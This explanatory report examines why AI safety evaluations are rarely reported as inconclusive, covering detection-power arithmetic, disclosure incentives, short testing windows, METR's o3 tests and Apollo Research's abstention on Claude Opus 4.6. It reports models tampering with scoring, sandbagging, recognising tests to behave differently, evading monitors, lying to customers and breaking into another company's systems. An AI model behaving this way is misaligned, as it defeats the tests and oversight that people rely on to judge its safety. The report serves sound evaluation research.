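# Why developers and evaluators rarely say that an AI safety test cannot settle the question

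## What an inconclusive safety test is, and what it costs to report one

A safety evaluation is one or more tests meant to show whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or tendency. For example, the model might be able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or it might tend to deceive users or work around restrictions. The large AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and they describe the tests and results in a system card, a report published with the model. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), publication gives the public evidence for a company's safety claims and lets outsiders scrutinise the methods. Both benefits depend on readers knowing how much a test could have shown. Sometimes a test cannot settle anything because it is too short, too easy or too obvious to the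 model as a test, and the people who know this have reasons not to say so.

### How developers test a model before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Staff tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training. One was a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Staff included it because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Some tests are automatic, such as virology problems that software scores. Others need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. In an uplift trial, experimenters measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

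Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, do much of the remaining testing. They may be paid or unpaid, and they usually rely on access the developer grants. Some are firms, such as Dyno Therapeutics, which worked with Anthropic on two of the biology tests. Others are non-profits, such as SecureBio, which tests biology capabilities, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Governments also run their own institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, a third party whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that Anthropic announced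 the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them through thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The final decision to accept or reject the recommendations belongs to the company's leadership, which is also responsible for the release date. Some developers go further and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated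 use. Much of the evidence for that argument comes from evaluations.

### Three outcomes, and how one passes for another

A test against a threshold can find the danger, rule it out or leave the question open. The September 2026 releases include an example of each.

OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the company had strengthened its protections in response.

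Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a conclusion is called a rule-out, and it goes further than finding no evidence that a model is above the threshold. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop such weapons, citing reasons including its poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

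The same system card contains an inconclusive result, meaning one that fits both a safe and an unsafe model. Anthropic tested whether the model could run a deceptive influence campaign on social media with little human help. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range the company associates with its threshold. But the scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between levels of ability, and Claude simulated the people the campaign was meant to deceive. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive and explained why.

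In that case the doubt was whether a high score meant danger. The opposite case, a clean result from a weak test, is easier to overlook because the usual wording hides the weakness. "We found no evidence of X" is true whether the search was thorough or cursory, and many readers will take it to mean that there is no X. OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of Astra concealing its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk of the model evading its monitors may largely be confined to simpler tasks. OpenAI gave no estimate with this statement of how likely the search was to catch such concealment. Just before it, OpenAI reports that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, can deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection.

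Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed three developers' reports in mid-2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the High threshold without saying what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind declared that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology, but shared only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison. Readers of the 2025 reports could not tell whether a test had ruled out a danger or left the question open, though the companies may have had explanations they did not publish. At least one developer has since explicitly called a result inconclusive,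 as Anthropic did with the influence test.

### What a clean result is worth

The two differ mainly in detection power, the probability that a test would reveal the danger if it were there. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance, before any testing, of having some dangerous capability, and the test never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, we would expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 to be safe.

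A test with 90% power catches 90 of the dangerous models and misses 10. That leaves 910 models with a clean result, and 10 of them are dangerous, or about 1.1%. A test with 20% power catches 20 and misses 80. Now 980 models have a clean result and 80 of them are dangerous, or about 8.2%. In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test and *d* is the detection power, the chance of danger after a clean result is

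*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Detection power | Chance of danger after a clean result (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Whichever row applies, the system card could report that the test found nothing. A reader who does not know the test's power cannot tell which row it is. A developer that wanted the remaining risk below 1% would need a test with about 91% power.

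The starting figure matters too. If the chance of danger was only 1% before the 20% test, it is still below 1% after a clean result. The model is then probably safe, but almost all of the reason for thinking so comes from outside the test.

For the simplest kind of evaluation, a fixed list of prompts, anyone can estimate the power in advance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. If the rate is one in 1,000, a list of 520 prompts (the length of AdvBench, a public benchmark) has only about a 41% chance of catching a harmful answer. Kaur also works through a harder and more realistic comparison, in which the acceptable model gives harmful answers too, at half the rate of the worse one. If the worse model's rate is one in 1,000,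 it is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to give no harmful answers on 520 prompts. In the example above, a test with no harmful answers would then lower the 10% to 7.9%. If the worse model's rate is one in 100, the same result would lower it to 0.8%.

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 clean answers cannot halve the odds that a model is dangerous if the harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 answers. Adding prompts is an expensive remedy, and a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones helps more. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt with it is as much evidence of safety as clean answers to roughly 4,400 prompts.

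These calculations assume that testers get the best out of the model and that the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on one set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change its behaviour. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that answers became somewhat more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Extra prompts help little, because if a model adopts a single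 policy for everything it takes to be a test, the tester may learn hardly more from a thousand answers than from one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some failures may also appear only in real use, so no test before release would catch them.

For most dangerous capabilities, then, nobody can put an exact number on detection power. An evaluator can still publish a limitation statement, which explains what a test could not show and why. Even basic facts about test conditions let a reader make a rough guess at detection power. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four business days with Astra, while a voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 or more as often necessary. Evaluation reports have rarely included such detail. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of these reports, found that most left out the evaluators' level of access to the model and their conflicts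 of interest.

### What candour costs

A developer that admits a test settled nothing has to delay the model's release or explain why it is releasing the model anyway. It can test for longer and lose revenue in the meantime, or release the model with the doubt on record and risk its reputation if something goes wrong. Developers do sometimes delay releases over safety concerns. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its cyber capabilities, though the reason there was a danger already found rather than an inconclusive test.

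A company can instead add safeguards as though the danger were real. Anthropic does this with known biological and chemical weapons. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes that threshold, and it applies the corresponding protections regardless. Admitting uncertainty is easy in such a case because the answer would change little, but it is harder when an inconclusive result would force a company to build safeguards it does not yet have, or to wait.

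Competition makes an inconclusive result more damaging to report. Brundage and colleagues warn that, without credible outside audits, careful developers spend more than less careful ones that make similar safety claims. A company that describes the weaknesses of its tests may look worse than a rival that ran the same tests and said nothing. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

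Employees who report an inconclusive test can face personal consequences. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Someone who writes "we cannot tell" a week before release is holding up colleagues who have a deadline. The field is also small, and a critic's next employer may well be a company the critic has annoyed. Protected dissent means rules that let staff or evaluators record and voice disagreement without losing their job, contract or access.

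An outside evaluator mainly risks losing access to a developer's models. According to NPR, no law in force in September 2026 required third-party evaluation of these models; the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Developers let evaluators in under individually negotiated contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, as OpenAI could with METR's report on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing still gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. A government institute is publicly funded, but without a legal mandate it also needs the developer's consent.

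A simple inequality describes the evaluator's position. Purely in terms of self-interest, candour about a weak test pays if

*q* × *L* > *a* × *V*,

where *q* is the chance that the weakness later comes to light if the evaluator keeps quiet, *L* is what the evaluator would then lose, *a* is the added chance of losing access because of candour, and *V* is what that access is worth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that access is worth $2 million to a small non-profit, counting the research and grants that depend on it, and that candour raises the chance of losing it by 15 percentage points. Candour then has an expected cost of $300,000. Suppose also that exposure would cost the non-profit $3 million in funding and trust, and that the weakness comes to light only if the model proves dangerous and somebody traces the failure back to the test. After a clean result from the 20% test above, the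 chance of danger is 8.2%. If people trace half of such cases, *q* is about 4% and silence has an expected cost of about $123,000. With these figures, candour has the lower expected cost only when the chance of exposure exceeds 10%.

The inequality leaves out harm to the public, since *L* covers only the evaluator's own loss. Many people take up this work because they worry about that harm, and their concern belongs on the left-hand side, although it is hard to quantify. Institutions can also change the other terms. A contract that guarantees access regardless of the findings lowers *a*, and a duty to publish test conditions raises *q*.

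### Why silence often goes unpunished

Readers might solve the problem themselves by assuming the worst whenever a report doesn't say how strong its tests are. Economists have studied this idea since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that buyers' suspicion of silence can push sellers to disclose what they know. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart that favours one model, and a wary buyer who wonders what the salesman has chosen not to show.

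The same argument, known as unravelling, applies to evaluators. Suppose four evaluators have tests with detection power of 90%, 60%, 40% and 20% (invented figures again). Each knows its own number and can easily prove it, and readers know this. If all four keep quiet, readers assume the average, 52.5%. The evaluators at 90% and 60% publish because their numbers are higher than that. Readers now know that the silent ones average 30%, so the evaluator at 40% publishes too. Only the evaluator with the weakest test is still silent, and readers can infer that its test is the weakest.

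The argument fails once readers are unsure whether the silent party has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who may or may not hold news about their firm. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) explain in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* that managers announce good news but stay silent about bad news, which makes them look the same as managers who have no news.

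Suppose, in the example, that half of all evaluators have never calculated the power of their tests, which average 52.5% like everyone else's. These evaluators are silent because they don't know the figure, so the evaluators at 20% and 40% can stay silent too without being identified. Readers who reason correctly will estimate the power of a silent evaluator's test at 45%. The evaluator at 60% still publishes, because 60 is better than 45, but the one at 40% has no reason to, and the one at 20% gets credit for a test more than twice as powerful as its own. This is close to the real situation, since power is hard to estimate and an evaluator cannot easily prove that it never made the estimate.

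Other conditions for unravelling also fail. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that a downside to disclosure is enough to keep those with weaker cases silent, and losing access is one such downside. Outsiders may also not know how much evidence exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model in which a trader with poor returns can pretend to have a shorter trading record. Similarly, a developer that ran ten tests could publish six and pretend it ran no others.

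Readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback, which the public seldom gets about a safety test.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a silent party was withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe one way this happens. If outsiders learn of bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers evidently had that information all along. Similarly, a developer that answers a critic with unpublished details of its tests reveals that it already had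 those details.

Good intentions do not remove the incentive either. Hummel and colleagues find that when the interests of managers and investors are roughly aligned, firms disclose extremely bad news and withhold moderately bad news. If evaluators behave similarly, one who shares the public's interest in safety would report a dangerous model but might still say nothing about a mediocre test.

But an evaluator that sometimes reports "we could not tell" makes its clean results more believable, because readers have seen that it will admit a failure. That credibility also matters to developers. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with governments and large customers, but an audit is worth little to those buyers if they do not trust the auditor. In the invented example, the non-profit would benefit from candour if the added credibility were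 worth more than about $177,000 to it.

An evaluator can also caveat too much. Writing "no evaluation can guarantee safety" in every report protects the author from blame, but if strong and weak tests get the same caveat, it doesn't help a reader tell a remaining risk of 1.1% from one of 8.2%. Anthropic's remark that it holds its rule-out on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" is of limited use for the same reason. Its explanation of the influence test is more useful because readers learn that the scores were near the ceiling and the targets were simulated, so they can see what went wrong and what a better test would need. Rules that mandate limitation statements have to require this kind of detail, or boilerplate will satisfy them.

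## METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and how long evaluators get

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and METR published its report on them the same day. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it had spent only two to three weeks on the work and warned that such tests could support only limited assurances. Most outside evaluators of new models have similarly little time.

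### What METR could establish about o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR's work took 15 days. METR's report gives the time as "only three weeks", as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR tested earlier snapshots of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them.

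METR's main measure was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model many software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, longer than METR had projected from earlier models.

METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. One task was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs o3 tampered with the scoring instead. For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they would record almost no running time. METR gave these runs a score of zero.

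A model that manipulates its score upwards might also lower it, hiding an ability to get through a test, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not be visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. According to OpenAI's summary, tests on a fully trained model allow outsiders to give only "limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require tests during development, tests for sandbagging, and an allowance for abilities that testers failed to draw out. The caveat about sandbagging is useful because it identifies a danger the test could have missed and the evidence that would help.

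The wording about limited assurances is less useful. Seven weeks earlier, METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, with seven days of access. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes "quick experiments" using an agent set-up (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) that METR had optimised for a different model, o1. The measured time horizon was around 30 minutes. The account ends with an identical sentence about limited assurances. The o3 test was at least twice as long and probably had more detection power, but readers could not learn that from the shared caveat. METR had been more direct in September 2024. After less than two weeks with o1-preview and o1-mini, it wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", which made clear that the test had not produced a rule-out.

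OpenAI released o3 despite METR's caveat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both models below the High threshold in all three risk categories it tracks. METR also kept its access, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three later evaluations in partnership with OpenAI. In the first, on GPT-5 in August 2025, METR again had three weeks but could say more about sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. METR therefore had some of the evidence it had wanted in April, though there is no evidence that its candour was the reason. Because METR's overall finding on o3 was reassuring, the case offers little evidence of how a developer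 would treat an evaluator whose doubts threatened a launch.

### The Financial Times report

Five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, says that months had been the norm. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* says that GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and one person familiar with that testing said that dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. Someone involved in testing o3 called the new pace "reckless".

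Windows Central also suggests that o3's testers might get less than a week. METR had longer, but OpenAI may have given other groups less time, and its own staff may have had less time with late versions of the model.

Critics also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for misuse, meaning given extra training on a dangerous subject such as biology, to see how much harm a determined user could do with them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had reportedly done this only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

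OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, and its spokesperson pointed to this framework when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

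OpenAI's reply about automation is plausible, and a rough calculation shows how much automation could matter. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 60 days of testing to find on average, about as long as in the GPT-4 account, and is equally likely to turn up on any given day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/60), which is 95% for a six-month test, 22% for a 15-day test and 11% for a seven-day test. If automation cuts the average to one week, the chance rises to 88% for the 15-day test and 63% for the seven-day test. Testers would have to work 12 times as fast for a 15-day test to do as well as a six-month one. The 60-day average rests on a single anonymous account. OpenAI could have made its reply much stronger by publishing how quickly its new tests found problems that the old ones had also found.

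### How long evaluators have had

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get days rather than weeks to test a model. The table below shows how long they had for models from GPT-4 onwards. The rows from miclchen need some caution because miclchen compiled that list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and only spot-checked it, though most entries quote the system card or the evaluator's report. Apollo Research, which appears in one row, is a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

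| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various testers | Up to six months | Windows Central |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months before release | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for o1-mini) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
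| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
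| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | SecureBio |

Testing windows have both grown and shrunk. METR's grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. The longest periods, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, covered large groups of testers who saw several versions, so they are not directly comparable with one organisation's access to one or two checkpoints. It is safer to compare each evaluator's own windows over time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays, and four business days with Astra five months later. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with each of those two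 Claude models. Recent windows tend to be shorter, but there are few figures, and the models differed in how much new testing they needed.

The table also leaves out every evaluator who did not publish a figure. For example, METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but not how long the work took.

### How a short window weakens a test

When time is short, evaluators often cut back on debugging first. Any large set of tasks includes some that are impossible or ambiguous because of faults, and a model that fails them looks weaker than it is. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, staff read many failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing those tasks raised the model's time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautioned that checking only the failures biases such a correction upwards. The change did not affect METR's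 conclusion, but it might have for a model close to a threshold.

Evaluators also need time for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model's score depends heavily on its agent set-up, and finding a good one takes trial and error. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex set-up, against 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's. An evaluator who only had time to try the Codex set-up would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of more than two and a half. Even METR could not compare the two set-ups on exactly the same tasks, because of infrastructure problems.

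Rare behaviour is easier to miss in fewer runs. If o3's true rate of cheating on the graphics-chip task was 5 in 24, three runs would have had a 50% chance of showing no cheating, and 24 runs about a 0.4% chance. Evaluators also need time to read the runs, because a cheat that nobody notices counts as a success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheats as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes.

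Developing new tests takes the most time. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build tools for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. They can use existing tools and public benchmarks to look for obvious problems. The lack of time for new tests matters more as models become too capable for the benchmarks, and it is why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results also vary for more reasons when evaluators test a whole system or several agents working together. Evaluators then need more runs to reach the same confidence.

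Finally, the evaluator may have no time to repeat its tests on the released version. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3. OpenAI's assurance that such checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models may well be right, but an evaluator who cannot rerun the tests has to trust it. A longer window does not solve this by itself, because if the release date stays fixed, the evaluator has to start on an earlier version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations. The evaluator needs both an early start and a few days with the final model.

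Some of these errors, such as failing to notice cheating, make a model look more capable than it is. But faulty tasks, poor set-ups and missed rare behaviour make it look safer, so on balance a rushed test is more likely to find no problem.

### How it weakens the report

An evaluator can only report the weaknesses it has found. METR could describe seven problematic tasks because its staff had spent time looking for them. An evaluator that skipped this check would have a worse test and less to say about the test's faults, so it would probably give only a general caveat.

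Evaluators also have to write their reports to a deadline. METR's reports on o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are each dated the day the model launched. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received its first checkpoint on 4 November 2025, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 14 November and published on 19 November. In those last five days it had to finish its checks, decide how to describe what it had not been able to do, and get OpenAI's approval for the text. A disagreement over one sentence about the test's limits could have delayed the report until after the launch, when fewer people would read it.

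METR has sometimes published its findings weeks after a model's release. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's report on it appeared in April. The extra weeks give an evaluator time to explain what went wrong, but the explanation comes too late to influence the decision to release. Sharing preliminary findings first, as METR did six days before GPT-5's launch, gives the developer something to act on, but the public still learns the limits of the test only after the model is released.

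### The developers' case, and the testers' reply

Short windows save a developer staff time and limit its security risk. Staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise the work, and those who can do this securely may have little time to spare. Evaluators may handle helpful-only versions of a model or learn how to get past its safeguards, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues accept both concerns but think companies can probably manage them with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and a single staff member who coordinates the evaluation.

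Some models don't need a month of testing. OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 performed below its existing reasoning models on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. A week of testing is easier to justify for such a model than for one that might be the first to cross a threshold.

Developers can also continue testing after a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and planned a general release some weeks later. OpenAI said that outside experts and partners stress-tested its safeguards during the preview and helped strengthen them. It called the period before general release its most extensive evaluation yet. A staged release is much better than testing that begins once everybody has the model, because the developer can still delay the wider launch if testers find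 a problem. However, the partners are already using the model by then, and the plan works only if the developer is willing to delay.

A team as large as the more than 70 experts that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put on GPT-5 might do the same work in less time, but extra staff help little if they cannot run more tests. In July 2026, testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they often shared a single connection to a model with other evaluators and quickly reached its usage limits. Some said they now got days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the models, so readers cannot check this claim against the published testing windows, but it fits the recent figures from SecureBio and the UK institute.

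Testing was also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to ask for even one more week.

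More time just before release would still leave some dangers untested. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running safety tests on its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds for any harm a model can do inside the company building it. An evaluator needs access during training to test for those harms, when the developer has not yet set a release date.

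## Apollo Research's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025. Both were looking for misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals the developer did not intend. As UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, this is harder to test than a capability, because testers need to learn what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave, not only what it can do. A model that recognises the test may behave well during it but still misbehave elsewhere.

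Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason in writing before acting. They never caught it sabotaging the work it was given. They treated this as some evidence of good behaviour, but warned that evaluation awareness made that evidence harder to interpret. Apollo faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and decided not to give an assessment.

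### Two checkpoints and no assessment

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic published the system card less than two weeks after the first. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which would take a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo co-wrote the summary of this work in the system card, and the summary ends with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

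Without that ending, many readers would have taken the summary's clean result as an endorsement.

The summary is on page 119 of a document of more than 200 pages. Anthropic introduced it frankly, writing that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results". The abstract does not mention Apollo and calls Opus 4.6 a well-aligned model, with about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5. The introduction thanks the external testers "for their assessment of Claude Opus 4.6", although Apollo, one of those testers, had declined to provide an assessment.

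Anthropic based its conclusion on other evidence. It had run about 2,400 automated investigations, in which a version of Opus 4.5 tried to provoke bad behaviour and scored the results, reviewed the training data, and collected reports from people who used the model before release. In three working days, AISI found no sabotage of safety research. The most unfavourable outside result came from Andon Labs, which had the model run a simulated vending-machine business. Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds, and it behaved this way more often than earlier models, though its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise profits. Anthropic's separate decision that the model was below the next capability thresholds relied on different tests and a staff survey.

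Much of this evidence has the weakness that Apollo identified, since a model can recognise an automated investigation too. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was good at telling tests from real use and did not always mention it. Unlike Apollo, the company was able to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and repeat some of its evaluations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) later noted that certain forms of misaligned behaviour increased in these repeat tests. Apollo had only observed that the problem existed, but these results gave Anthropic at least a rough idea of how much it mattered.

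### What an abstention tells a reader

Apollo's statement implies that its tests had no chance of detecting misalignment, so the results should not change readers' estimate of how likely Opus 4.6 is to be misaligned. This probably understates the tests' value slightly, since some misaligned models would misbehave even in an obvious test, and Apollo's preliminary work might have caught one of those. But Apollo avoided the much larger error of letting people think that two early checkpoints and some preliminary tests were enough to rule out misalignment.

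Readers also learn from an abstention that an evaluator tried to assess a model and failed. If Anthropic had left out the summary, its system card would have looked like the card of a model that Apollo had never tested. An evaluator's abstentions make its clean reports more credible only if readers see them, and in this case Anthropic decided whether to publish.

The summary is almost useless as a measure of risk, though. Apollo did not say how often the model had mentioned a test, how many runs it had done, what the further experiments would have been or how many weeks they would have taken. Rates of 30% and 95% would both be high, but a tester could do much more with a model at 30%. AISI had similarly little time with Opus 4.6, but it published figures and listed specific limits: the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, might wait until it was confident of escaping notice, or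 might behave differently because it recognised the test. That is more useful to a reader than an abstention, although AISI's headline finding of no research sabotage is easier to quote without the limits.

Apollo's abstention did not stop the release either. No law required an outside assessment, so Anthropic could release the model without one. A report of a specific danger gives a developer something to fix and critics something to ask about. Apollo had reported only that it didn't know, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that it had other evidence.

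It is hard to tell whether Apollo suffered for its candour. Anthropic wrote in the card that it remained interested in testing with Apollo. Nine months later, the outside testers of Claude Mythos 5.2 were AISI, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Apollo's absence could have many explanations, including its own change of strategy.

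### Why a clean result means little when the model recognises the test

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of test runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. (The figures are invented.) The table shows what a tester learns from 100 runs if the model had a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing.

| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Chance of catching it in 100 runs | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
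|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.07% |
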